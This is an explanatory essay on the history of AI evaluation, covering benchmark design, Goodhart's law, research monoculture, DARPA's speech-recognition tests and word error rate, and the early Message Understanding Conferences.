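# Safety benchmarks and research monoculture: what the DARPA-era evaluation programmes showed

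## What a benchmark is and what a research monoculture would be

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence, is a standard test for comparing systems. It consists of a task, a dataset with a test portion, and a metric, which is the rule that turns a system's outputs on the test into a number. Researchers in most branches of the field now report their results as benchmark scores. This practice comes largely from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which from the mid-1980s organised speech and language research around shared tasks with fixed metrics. Researchers in computer vision and machine learning adopted it, and both fields progressed quickly. Some sociologists hold that benchmarking also narrowed these fields. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that it helped to concentrate AI research on one method, deep learning, the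 training of large neural networks with many layers.

AI safety researchers now use benchmarks too. These measure, for example, how often a language model declines dangerous requests or how often attackers get past its safeguards. It is not yet clear whether such tests are narrowing safety research. The older programmes are relevant because they ran long enough for their side effects to show.

### The parts of a benchmark

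Suppose a hospital receives thousands of written messages from patients and wants software that picks out the urgent ones. The task is to read a message and label it urgent or not urgent. The data are 10,000 old messages, each with a nurse's label. The hospital publishes 8,000 of them, which anyone may use to build a program by any method. It keeps back the other 2,000 as a held-out test set, so that a program can't score well by memorising the answers. The metric is accuracy, the share of the 2,000 messages that a program labels correctly. The hospital posts all the scores in a public ranking, called the leaderboard.

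Now suppose 100 of the 2,000 test messages are urgent. One team's program catches 90 of them and raises 150 false alarms, so it makes 160 mistakes and scores 92%. Another team's program labels every message "not urgent". It misses all 100 urgent messages but makes no other mistakes, so it tops the leaderboard with 95%. The hospital could instead measure the share of urgent messages caught, but then a program that flags everything would score 100%. The task and the data stay the same, so the choice of metric determines which program looks like progress.

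Even with a sensible metric, a score is only an estimate. The average error on the test messages stands in for the average error on all the messages the hospital will ever receive. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify this inference: the test data are independent of the program, they are independent random draws from the same population as the future cases, and there are enough of them. With 2,000 messages, a score of 92% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so a lead of half a point may well be luck. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

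Leaderboards make the independence condition hard to meet. Teams submit a program, look at the score, make small changes and submit again, keeping the changes that raise the score. This is called hill climbing. Some of the changes help with all messages, but others only fit the quirks of these 2,000. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, points out that this feedback makes the model depend on the held-out data, which invalidates the usual statistical guarantees.

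In practice the damage has often been smaller than feared. Hardt, a computer scientist, returned to the subject in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, where he writes that machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet even though statisticians prescribed locking them away. When researchers compared image classifiers across datasets, the ranking of the models largely held, although their scores did not. Benchmark rankings can therefore help a hospital choose between two programs, but the scores are less help if it has to know whether 92% is good enough.

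### The common task method

Benchmarks existed before DARPA used them. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace the practice to the 1960s, when computer buyers ran standard programs on several machines to decide which to purchase. DARPA added a way of organising work around the test, called the common task method or Common Task Framework. The statistician David Donoho lists its ingredients in a 2017 article on the history of data science: a public training dataset, enrolled competitors who all try to derive a prediction rule from it, and a referee who runs each rule on test data that the competitors cannot see and reports the score. According to Koch and Peterson, in DARPA's original scheme the winner would get the grant, and every entrant had to share its methods.

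Donoho also relays the linguist Mark Liberman's summary of how such contests tend to go. Error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off at a point that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Progress usually comes from many small improvements, and people reuse the shared data in unplanned ways.

Many later benchmarks have no referee. Developers download the test, run it themselves and publish the result. The benchmark and the method can fail separately, so it helps to distinguish them. The hospital's accuracy metric is misleading even with an honest referee, and a well-chosen metric is of little use if the competitors have already seen the answers. According to Raji and colleagues, DARPA's method suited narrow practical jobs such as transcribing speech, where one can compare the test with the job itself. They think researchers were wrong to extend it to "general"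 abilities such as language understanding, where there is no such job to compare the test with.

### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where testers cannot observe traits such as intelligence directly and have to infer them from answers. The hospital's score measures agreement with nurses' labels. It is good evidence that a program will sort this hospital's messages much as its nurses would, but weaker evidence that the program recognises emergencies, since the nurses may have missed some, and weaker still for a hospital whose patients write in another language. For this reason, Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a score, so the same score can support a modest claim but not a larger one. Bean and colleagues found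 that 78% of the benchmark articles they reviewed defined what they were measuring, and that nearly half of those definitions were contested ("harmlessness" is one of their examples). Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the measures had broken down, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, and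 the hospital could meet any of them:

- Regressional: the program with the highest score out of fifty is probably good and also probably lucky, so it will do somewhat worse in use.
- Extremal: a higher score goes with a more useful program in the ordinary range, but the link may not hold among programs tuned to the last decimal.
- Causal: the hospital, wanting better scores, tells its nurses to put only clear-cut messages in the test. Scores rise and no patient is better off.
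- Adversarial: a vendor who wants the contract gets hold of the test messages and trains on them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. Pushing harder can be counterproductive when very large gaps are not especially rare. Anyone who invokes the law against a benchmark therefore also has to examine how far its score can diverge from its purpose.

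### Organic evaluation, formal evaluation and epistemic monoculture

Sciences long judged research without leaderboards, through what Koch and Peterson call organic evaluation. A few reviewers approve a paper for publication, and the wider field then decides what it is worth by building on it or ignoring it. Researchers weigh novelty, robustness, cost, explanatory power and other qualities that no single number captures. The process can take years, and a claim that caused excitement at first may turn out to be weak.

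Formal evaluation is judgement by a fixed, usually numerical, test. A central body sets the standard, only one or a few values count, everyone follows the same procedure, and the result comes quickly. Most sciences use both formal evaluation and judgement on theoretical grounds. In Koch and Peterson's example, a microbiologist may study a class of bacterium for years on theoretical grounds, but once that work becomes the basis of a treatment, people want a clear and timely verdict.

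Organic evaluation may leave funders unable to tell whether a field is making progress. Koch and Peterson think AI was in this state before the late 1980s, with rival schools and no agreed way to settle their disputes. With formal evaluation, whoever sets the test also sets the field's values, and researchers lose some of their freedom to judge one another's work.

Koch and Peterson think that relying on formal evaluation alone can produce an epistemic monoculture. They define this as a research community organised around a handful of organisations, a constrained line of research and a single epistemic value (a quality for which scientists prize a piece of work, such as accuracy or simplicity). They borrow the word from farming, where planting a single crop can be very productive but reduces biodiversity. In their usage, a popular method creates a monoculture only if other approaches make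 up a shrinking share of the field, even if their output holds steady as the field grows. They think it is impossible to say whether such a field is better or worse at producing knowledge, but they credit AI's monoculture with much of the field's speed.

Algorithmic monoculture, which is distinct from research monoculture, means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, as when all the employers in a city screen applicants with one product. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next candidate on the same list, with the same errors, whereas its own evaluator would have ranked the candidates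 independently. They prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would make better hires on average if neither used it.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are less worried. They note that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without work under one algorithm as under many, so they reject the common complaint that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. They are more persuaded by the objection that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar types of candidate over untried ones, though combining many algorithms might recover what is lost.

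Algorithmic monoculture and research monoculture can each exist without the other. Every bank could buy the same credit-scoring model while researchers worked on a dozen alternatives, and researchers could all pursue one method while companies deployed hundreds of separately trained models. Hedden and Raghavan also warn against condemning algorithmic monoculture based on a quick comparison with crops, and the same warning applies to research. A field of wheat can fail all at once because its plants share a weakness, but a claim that the work in a research field shares one needs evidence from that field's own history.

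### Three kinds of narrowing

People who discuss research monoculture tend to conflate three things: everyone using one metric, everyone using one method, and everyone studying one kind of problem. A field can have any of these without the others.

Koch and Peterson write that predictive accuracy was the dominant metric in machine learning in the 1990s and 2000s, yet decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks all flourished. They explain that reviewers and theorists still cared about other qualities, such as how few examples a method needed, and that data and computing power were too scarce for any one method to pull far ahead. DARPA ran its first benchmark contest in 1987, some 25 years before deep learning took over. Relying on a single metric therefore cannot have been sufficient by itself to produce a monoculture, and Koch and Peterson also point to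 larger datasets, faster chips and corporate money.

Researchers can also use one metric for many problems. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks on subjects ranging from reasoning to computer code and found that 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as right only if it is the same as the reference answer. The opposite pattern is to try many methods on one problem, as researchers did for years when they tested new techniques on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

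The harms differ too. A single metric hides whatever it leaves out, as accuracy hid the missed emergencies. If a field has only one method and that method reaches a limit, the field has no replacement ready. Working on a single kind of problem leaves others unstudied, however good the metric and however varied the methods. This is probably the hardest narrowing to notice from inside the field, because problems that nobody works on have no leaderboards.

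### Questions for each case

To judge how a benchmark affected a field, we first need to know who chose the metric and why. A funder comparing grantees may accept a cruder metric than someone who has to use the system. We then need to know whether the metric improved the systems' performance, encouraged data sharing or simply ended old arguments.

It is harder to establish which approaches a benchmark displaced. Publication counts can show that an approach declined after a benchmark was introduced, but researchers may have dropped it because it worked less well, which is what a good test should lead them to do. Stronger evidence of displacement is an approach that lost funding or its place at conferences while it still did something useful that the metric did not measure.

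Another question is whether the score kept tracking the goal. The leaderboard cannot show this, because a score can keep rising after it stops tracking the goal. The hospital would have to check whether patients with emergencies were reaching a doctor sooner. If the score did stop tracking the goal, the last question is what corrected it: fresh test data, a second metric, human judges, a critic from outside the programme, or nothing.

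## Speech recognition: DARPA's tests and the word error rate

In the 1960s two publications by John Pierce did much to end American government funding for language technology. Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had managed the team that invented the transistor, chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), whose 1966 report examined machine translation. According to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022), the committee concluded that the country already had enough human translators. It found that people read machine translations more slowly and understood less of them, even after editing, and that the editing made them more expensive than ordinary translation. It recommended supporting linguistics as a science and building tools to help human translators. American research on machine translation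 virtually stopped for more than ten years.

Pierce turned to speech in 1969 with "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He said the field attracted funders the way schemes for turning water into gasoline did. He wrote that researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems that did little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything for certain. He wanted simple experiments with definite outcomes. He also doubted that anyone needed to talk to a computer, since keyboards worked very well.

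DARPA nevertheless made one more attempt, the Speech Understanding Research programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976. KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program* summarises the programme's target. By 1976 a system had to keep semantic error below 10% on sentences that used a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and an artificial grammar, spoken in a quiet room by cooperative speakers with a General American accent. A semantic error was a misinterpretation that would make the system do the wrong thing, so a system could mishear a word and still pass.

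Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the target, but its grammar allowed only a narrow range of sentences, and people disagreed about how much it had proved. The teams had also built their systems around different subjects, so nobody could tell from the scores which approach was best. DARPA then stopped funding speech research for about ten years. Without a common test, the programme was hard to defend against critics like Pierce, even though it had a numerical target.

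### The restart and who deserves credit for it

DARPA resumed funding speech recognition around 1986. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, with restarting the funding by emphasising evaluation. They think no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. The linguist Mark Liberman also credits Wayne. In Koch and Peterson's account, however, another manager, Allen Sears, had a small budget in 1985 and proposed a competition on unseen data because it would show DARPA at once what it was getting for its money. Wayne, who had just arrived from the National Security Agency, saw the idea's potential and organised the first competition in 1987.

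Documents from the time support a large role for Sears. The foreword to DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop held that March, names "Commander Sears" as manager of the speech programme. Sears told the participants that performance evaluation would get considerable attention at the meeting, and two of the laboratories had just run the first tests. The idea seems to have come before Wayne, though he may well deserve the credit for what the programme became over the following decades.

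David Pallett wrote the test procedures at the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. His *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* traces them to a DARPA draft of December 1985, his visits to the laboratories in the summer of 1986, and a model for assessing speech recognisers that he had published in 1985.

In March 1987 the Bureau chose the test sentences, but each laboratory scored its own output with its own software. For the next round, in October, the Bureau wrote a standard scoring program and gave it to everyone. *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) describes the mature rules. DARPA consulted the researchers and published a detailed definition of the task at the start of a project. NIST maintained the scoring software and made it public. Researchers received training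 data and a practice test set. The rule that participants share their methods was meant to answer Pierce's complaint that nobody learned anything.

### How to calculate a word error rate

The metric at the centre of these tests was the word error rate. Suppose someone says this ten-word sentence to a system that answers questions about ships:

> list the ships that will reach port before next Friday

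The system transcribes it as:

> list ships that will reach the fort before next Friday

The scorer lines up the two sentences so that as many words as possible match. The system left out "the" before "ships", which is a deletion. It added a "the" that nobody said, which is an insertion. It transcribed "port" as "fort", which is a substitution. Dividing these three errors by the ten words spoken gives a word error rate of 30%.

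The system got eight of the ten words right, so one could also call it 80% correct. The two figures don't add up to 100% because the percentage correct ignores insertions. A system could therefore raise its percentage correct by outputting extra words, some of which might match. The word error rate removes the incentive to do this because it counts insertions as errors, which also means that it can exceed 100%. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* gives typical figures for the October 1987 systems running without a grammar: 78% substitutions, 75% insertions and 1.5% deletions, or about 155% in total.

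The alignment is the only difficult step. In a badly garbled transcript, some wrong words line up with the right ones by chance, and the scoring program counts a deletion and an unrelated insertion as a single substitution. A researcher named Hunt simulated this. In a case with true insertion and deletion rates of 100% and 26.9%, the program reported 73.2% and 0.16%. For a good system, with 96% of words correct, the program was almost exactly right. The metric therefore made the worst systems look better than they were, but had little effect on the ranking of the best ones.

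The more serious weakness is that the word error rate counts all errors equally. In the ship example, both errors with "the" are harmless, while "fort" for "port" could ruin the answer. Koch and Peterson report that people in the programme knew the measure was crude. Its advantage was that a computer could calculate it in the same way for everybody.

### The tests of 1987 and 1988

People usually describe the first tests as a contest between two philosophies. BYBLOS, a system from the research company BBN, represented one of them. It used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the product of a series of states, such as the beginning, middle and end of the "p" in "port". The models are called hidden because only the sounds can be observed, not the states. Each state has a probability of producing each kind of sound and a probability of giving way to the next state, which allows for fast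 and slow talkers. A computer estimates these probabilities from recordings and their transcripts. To recognise a new sentence, it searches for the sequence of words that would have been most likely to produce those sounds, while also taking into account which words tend to follow which.

*Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989), BBN's final report to DARPA, describes how BYBLOS used several models for each speech sound, because a sound changes with its neighbours. BBN could train these models with just a list of the words spoken, without anyone marking by hand where each sound began and ended, so it could use far more training data.

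Carnegie Mellon's ANGEL, by contrast, relied more on what experts knew about speech. It labelled the signal with possible speech sounds, located the vowel at the centre of each syllable, and looked for words that spanned one or more of these centres. Its lexicon drew on more than 150 hand-written pronunciation rules, including one that allowed for speakers who give "Columbia" three syllables instead of four. ANGEL also weighed its candidates by probability, so the contrast was not absolute.

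Koch and Peterson write that the hidden Markov model narrowly won in 1987, to everyone's surprise, and won decisively the following year against a larger field. Pallett's notes make the 1987 result look doubtful. In March 1987 BBN tested a speaker-dependent system, trained on recordings of the same four people who read its 100 test sentences. Carnegie Mellon's system was tested on ten people whose speech it had not been trained on. Carnegie Mellon reported its results about a month after BBN, for a different 100 sentences, and each laboratory scored its own results. A narrow lead under those conditions is very weak evidence that one method was better than the other.

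The test conditions improved quickly. In October 1987, the best results under standard scoring were about 96% of words correct and a word error rate of about 6.5%. The first fair comparison came in June 1988, when Pallett gave every laboratory the same 300 sentences from 12 speakers, required the same grammar, and excluded the test speakers from a standard training set for the speaker-independent systems. But by then Carnegie Mellon had its own hidden Markov model system, Sphinx, and had reported results for it in April. SRI International also switched to hidden Markov models. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* describes DECIPHER, a system of this kind that SRI presented at a DARPA workshop in 1989.

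BBN had also found good evidence for its method before the shared tests began. In 1985 it tried BYBLOS on a 334-word electronic mail task with three speakers. Adding models that accounted for neighbouring sounds raised accuracy from 76% to 90%, without a grammar. The shared tests probably did more to persuade other laboratories than to produce new findings. Persuasion still mattered, because linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, a BBN scientist whom Koch and Peterson interviewed.

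The scorer was neutral, but the design of the test was less so. BBN, one of the competitors, helped to specify the vocabulary, wrote the sentences after long discussions with Navy staff, and defined the standard grammars that limited which words could follow which. It therefore knew the test much better than the other competitors did. Schwartz and colleagues explain that BBN "inherited" this job because its BYBLOS system was the first in the programme to give reasonable results. Somebody had to do the work, and nothing suggests that BBN cheated.

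The first rounds also tested whether the systems could cope with live speech, but DARPA soon dropped this test. Visitors went to BBN and Carnegie Mellon and read sentences into a microphone. In March 1987 the systems managed only three to five sentences in half an hour. By October they could respond in about ten times the time it took to say the sentence. These sessions took a lot of effort to arrange, and the June 1988 round did without them. Scoring recordings took less effort, so everyone came to compare systems by their accuracy on recordings.

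### Why DARPA kept changing the task

The early tests used a task called Resource Management, in which speakers read aloud questions and commands about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. BBN generated the roughly 2,800 sentences from a fixed set of patterns, and the laboratories had the texts. Pallett noted that some teams had adapted their grammars to this finite set, including the test sentences. He also warned that anyone who ran the test material repeatedly to compare methods was in effect training on it, and he held back some recordings for later rounds.

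The grammars made a large difference to the score. A grammar's perplexity is roughly the average number of words the system has to choose between at each point. The perplexity of Resource Management was 1,000 with no grammar, about 60 with a grammar that allowed any pair of words found in the sentence patterns, and 10 with the patterns themselves. BBN found that word errors rose roughly with the square root of the perplexity.

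When people at a Navy laboratory made up new sentences for the same task, most of the sentences broke the rules of both grammars. BBN then compared the word-pair grammar with a statistical grammar that treated unusual word sequences as unlikely instead of impossible. On independent test data, the error rate was 22% with the word-pair grammar and 10% with the statistical one. Some of the apparent success on Resource Management therefore came from knowing in advance what people could say.

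DARPA addressed this by moving to harder tasks. A NIST chart, whose labels survive in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, shows that between 1988 and 2003 the tests progressed from read speech to spontaneous speech, telephone conversation and broadcasts, and added noisy recordings, other microphones and foreign languages.

In the Air Travel Information System task (ATIS), people asked for flight information in their own words. In February 1992, the BYBLOS system had a word error rate of 6.2% on the 687 questions whose answers NIST could mark, and 9.4% on all 971 (Kubala, Barry and colleagues, 1992). Another task used sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*, and later from other business publications, with vocabularies that grew from 5,000 words to an unlimited number. By the mid-1990s, the best systems got about 7% of these words wrong. Switchboard used telephone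 conversations between strangers, with false starts, "uh"s and bad lines, and the best systems got about 40% of the words wrong. For radio and television news, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives a lowest error rate of 16.2% for 1997 and 13.5% for 1998.

Error rates thus fell within each task and jumped when a new one began. The jumps were useful because a team that had fitted its system to naval commands lost that advantage when it had to transcribe a phone call, whereas a real improvement in modelling speech was likely to carry over. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that systems built for one collection of recordings generally did worse on another, because teams had tuned the vocabulary, grammar, noise handling and much else to the first. No single system could have achieved all the best scores in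 his survey. But changing the task also meant that nobody could directly compare an error rate from 1998 with one from 1988.

Lippmann also compared the machines with people. Even on clear speech read aloud in quiet conditions, machines often made more than ten times as many errors as human listeners, and the gap grew with noise and spontaneous speech. On strings of spoken digits, the best machine got 0.72% of the strings wrong, compared with 0.009% for people. A leaderboard of machines alone would have shown 0.72% as the best result without showing how much better people did.

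Changing the task could not fix a problem with the word error rate, because nearly every task kept that metric. For ATIS, unlike the other tasks, NIST also scored whole systems on whether they answered the traveller's question. BBN's system, the best of the seven tested, had a word error rate of 6.2% but a weighted error score of 43.7 on the same 687 questions. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since the weighting means that 43.7 is not simply the percentage of wrong answers, but they show that a system could transcribe nearly all the words and still fail to answer many questions correctly. The gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness has persisted in other forms. In *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (2021), Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues at Google observe that systems with impressive benchmark results still struggle when people use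 them for different purposes.

### What participants gained

Many researchers disliked the programme at first. Liberman recalls the complaint that it was "like being in first grade again", with someone telling you exactly what to do and then testing you over and over. Followers of Pierce had a different objection, that you can't turn water into gasoline no matter what you measure.

Liberman gives several reasons why it worked anyway. Funders could start a programme without fear of being fooled and could see progress from year to year, so they kept funding the work. The scoring software was public and automatic, so researchers could also use it privately between evaluations, and people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Because everyone used the same data and metric, they could understand and reuse one another's results. Many groups found this so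 valuable that they took part without DARPA funding.

BBN's report contains a good example of the sharing. BBN found to its surprise that its BYBLOS system did best with only one pronunciation per word, because extra pronunciations made different words look more alike. The common test made this finding more than one laboratory's opinion. Some other laboratories were using ten or more pronunciations per word. BBN passed on the advice, and Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx improved dramatically when its developers removed the alternatives.

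The programme also made data easier to get. Before the 1990s, organisations mostly kept their recordings to themselves or released them on inconsistent terms, which shut out smaller companies and universities. In 1992 DARPA paid to set up the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. The consortium collects language data and distributes it to its members. Cieri and colleagues, who work there, count more than 900 datasets in its catalogue.

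It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the tests. The summary of Liberman and Wayne's 2020 history of the field in Interactive AI Magazine also lists strong multiyear funding, larger datasets and rapidly growing computing power. With all of those, the field would probably have advanced under another system of evaluation, though researchers might have argued more about who was ahead.

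The tests may also have favoured statistical methods. Liberman argues that when every program has to interpret the same ambiguous evidence, the task becomes a sort of gambling game, at which these methods do well. They also need large training sets, so shared data becomes more valuable and draws more people into the common tasks. He presents this as a virtue, but it also means that a theory of how people produce or understand speech received no credit unless it reduced the number of wrong words.

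### The argument for raising the error rate

The best-known objection came from Hervé Bourlard, a speech researcher who worked on neural networks. In a 1995 conference paper, *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, he argued that pursuing only the approaches that reduce the word error rate often suppresses innovation. He published a longer version with Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan the following year.

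The argument is that replacing one part of a leading system with something really new will almost certainly raise the error rate at first, because researchers have spent years tuning the parts to fit one another. The rate may later fall below its old level, but only after other people have spent years tuning the new system too. If reviewers and funders accept only reductions, nobody will start such work. Bourlard described one line of work that he considered a success in the end, although it had at one point pushed the error rate to 130%.

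In *Show What You Know*, Hermansky and Morgan (2003) restated the point mathematically. Let the error be a function F(P), where P stands for all the choices that go into a system. If F has only one valley, making small changes and keeping those that reduce the error will eventually reach the bottom. If F has many valleys, the same procedure leads to the bottom of whichever valley it started in, and the error has to rise for a while before the system can reach a deeper one. Hill climbing has this weakness in any field, not just speech recognition.

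The journal that carried the 1996 article also published replies, including "Five speculations (and a divertimento)" by Frederick Jelinek, who had led IBM's work on statistical speech recognition. Hermansky and Morgan later cited Jelinek's reply in support of the view that many of Pierce's criticisms had been valid, so the two camps had some common ground, including wanting experiments from which people learned something.

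A strong practical objection to Bourlard's argument is that most ideas that raise the error rate are bad. The argument explains why a good idea may look bad, but it offers no way to recognise one. A funder who sees the error rate rise can't tell whether the team's approach will eventually lower it, and a rule that excused poor results would also have excused those of Pierce's "mad inventors".

In their 2003 paper, Hermansky and Morgan propose that journals decide what to publish by the importance of the question and the skill of the experiment, whether the error rate rises or falls. They had noticed that the hypothesis in a typical speech paper was almost always that the system would improve. As reviewers and editors, they rarely received papers about failures, and they suspected that authors were censoring themselves. They also wanted researchers to push a technique until it broke and report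 where that happened. A field could adopt these proposals and still use the error rate to rank systems.

Kenneth Church helped to lead the return to data-driven methods in language research and co-founded a workshop for such work in 1993, but he later complained about what happened to the rest of the field. Evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s and standard ten years later. In a 2011 passage that Church and Hestness reprint, he wrote, "At the time, all we wanted was a seat at the table," and added that "now there is no longer much room for anything else." Church and Hestness still think evaluation is much better than letting the highest-paid person's opinion decide, but they worry that publication now depends on numbers and little else, so researchers no longer have to explain why a method works. *Position* (2026) makes much the same complaint about machine learning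 as a whole, and proposes that researchers judge papers by their ideas.

Church's testimony deserves some weight because he was on the winning side and had no defeated position to defend. But it is still an impression, and it concerns language research in general, where the speech tests were only one influence. Within speech, *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (2009) reports on a group of experts who were asked to find directions that could lead to major shifts in the field, especially ones that researchers had not adequately pursued or funded. The organisers presumably thought that some promising directions had been neglected.

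### Did the metric hold back neural networks?

Neural networks are the natural test of Bourlard's argument, because he and Morgan had spent years combining them with hidden Markov models, and they eventually took over speech recognition. In 2011 Microsoft researchers reported that a deep neural network cut word errors on a standard test of telephone conversations by about a third, and most of the field adopted such networks within a few years. If judging systems by word error rate had kept networks out until then, it would have delayed the field by some 15 years.

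There is little sign that the word error rate kept neural networks out of the tests. In Lippmann's survey, a neural network had the best published result on one small task, recognising spoken letters of the alphabet, with an error rate of 5%. ISIP's *BN Recognition Systems*, a slide that compares entrants in DARPA's 1998 broadcast news tests, includes a Cambridge University system built on recurrent neural networks. Koch and Peterson give other reasons for the loss of interest in networks in the late 1990s, none of which depended on the metric. Training a network took a great deal of fiddling and might not find a good solution, ordinary processors were slow at it, and custom chips cost too much.

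The way neural networks eventually succeeded also counts against the argument. The 2011 system kept the hidden Markov model and used the network only to match sounds to states. It lowered the error rate immediately, without the long period of worse results that Bourlard had thought almost unavoidable. It was also similar to the hybrids he and Morgan had been building, which suggests that they were right about the method but too pessimistic about how it would fare when judged by error rate.

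Once neural networks could outperform other methods, the shared metric helped them gain acceptance. The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls that deep learning carried a lot of stigma, and that it took striking results on a benchmark everyone understood to change people's minds. He was speaking mainly of images, but the same is probably true of speech, where hidden Markov models had earlier overcome linguists' scorn in this way.

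A weaker form of the argument still stands. When a field rewards small reductions in error, few groups have a reason to spend years on a method that is behind. If more people had worked on neural networks in the 1990s, they might have solved the training problems sooner, though this can't be tested. Neural networks are also a favourable example for the metric, because they eventually succeeded. If researchers permanently abandoned a good idea because of its word error rate, no later success would have revealed the mistake.

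A neglected problem is easier to identify than a neglected method, and one example is teaching systems to reject what they don't recognise. Hermansky and Morgan point out that since the 1950s speech researchers had mostly asked systems to pick the right item from a closed list. They wonder how the field would have developed if it had concentrated instead on rejecting everything not on the list, such as unknown words, coughs and slamming doors. Pallett's rules for March 1987 discouraged such work by requiring laboratories to calculate sentence scores over all the test sentences, including any that the system rejected. A system that declined to guess therefore scored no better than one that guessed wrong, although a naval officer asking about ships would much prefer no answer to a wrong one.

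## Text understanding and search: the MUC and TREC evaluations

An answer key for text understanding is much harder to write than one for a speech test, where people can easily agree on which words a speaker said. In December 1988, fifty researchers met near Philadelphia to discuss how to evaluate language systems. Zue reports in *Prosody, Performance Evaluation, Databases, and ISAT*, a 1989 workshop summary, that the group on semantics could not agree on which phenomena to test, let alone how to test them.

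Two series of government-backed tests avoided this problem by scoring systems on a practical job. In the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), which ran from 1987 to 1998, systems extracted facts from reports and entered them in a form. In the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1992, systems searched a large collection for relevant documents. DARPA supported both, and both used the common task method. Until 1995, MUC's organisers set one kind of task for everyone, whereas TREC's participants could propose new tasks and its organisers could retire old ones.

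### Filling in templates

Chinchor, Lewis and Hirschman (1993) recall in *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems* that before 1987 researchers usually built a language system and then debugged it on a set of examples, some of them made up. Nobody ran blind tests on new text. Beth Sundheim organised the first MUC in 1987 at a Navy laboratory in San Diego. Six groups ran their systems on naval messages about ship sightings and battles, but there was no set task or score, and the participants asked for both.

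For the second conference, in 1989, the groups got a template, a form with ten slots for such things as what happened, who did it, where and when. Zue's summary records that it was unclear whether the systems could do enough of the task in the time allowed, and whether the scores would measure what the organisers wanted. Each group scored its own output by hand, and their scoring varied so much that everyone agreed they needed a stricter procedure. For MUC-3, in 1991, the organisers supplied a scoring program and 1,300 practice articles about terrorism in Latin America, most of them translated from Spanish. The template now had 18 slots.

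One test article, a Colombian television report from September 1989, mentions three attacks in Medellín, on a bank, a police station and a fast-food restaurant. The correct output was two templates, because the task's definition of terrorism excluded attacks on the police. The restaurant template lists "two men" as the perpetrators, the restaurant as the target, and an injured policeman among the effects.

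Suppose the answer key for the restaurant has ten filled slots. A system fills eight of them and gets six right, but it gives the wrong date and wrongly lists the policeman as dead. Recall is the share of the answer key that the system got right, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of the system's answers that were right, here 6 out of 8, or 75%.

A system can raise its precision by answering only when the text is very clear, and can often raise its recall by guessing freely. For MUC-4, in 1992, the organisers therefore added the F-measure, which combines the two:

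F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

P is precision, R is recall, and β sets how much recall matters. With β = 1 the two count equally, the formula reduces to 2PR / (P + R), and the system above scores 67%. With β = 2 its score drops to 62.5%, because its recall is lower than its precision. A system that fills in only the date, correctly, has 100% precision and 10% recall. The ordinary average of these is 55%, but the F-measure with β = 1 is only 18%, so a system can't score well by neglecting either one.

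Like the word error rate, these measures treat small and serious errors the same, so getting the date wrong by a day lowers the score as much as reporting that a living policeman is dead.

### From full analysis to shallow patterns

Of the 15 systems at MUC-3, six started by analysing the grammar of each sentence, four relied on expectations about meaning, and five only matched patterns of words. Chinchor and colleagues found "a healthy diversity of approaches" among the best systems. Sundheim and Chinchor's *Survey of the Message Understanding Conferences* reports that pattern matching did well only in combination with linguistic methods. The two systems without any linguistic processing barely improved the following year. At this stage, groups that did more linguistic analysis tended to score better.

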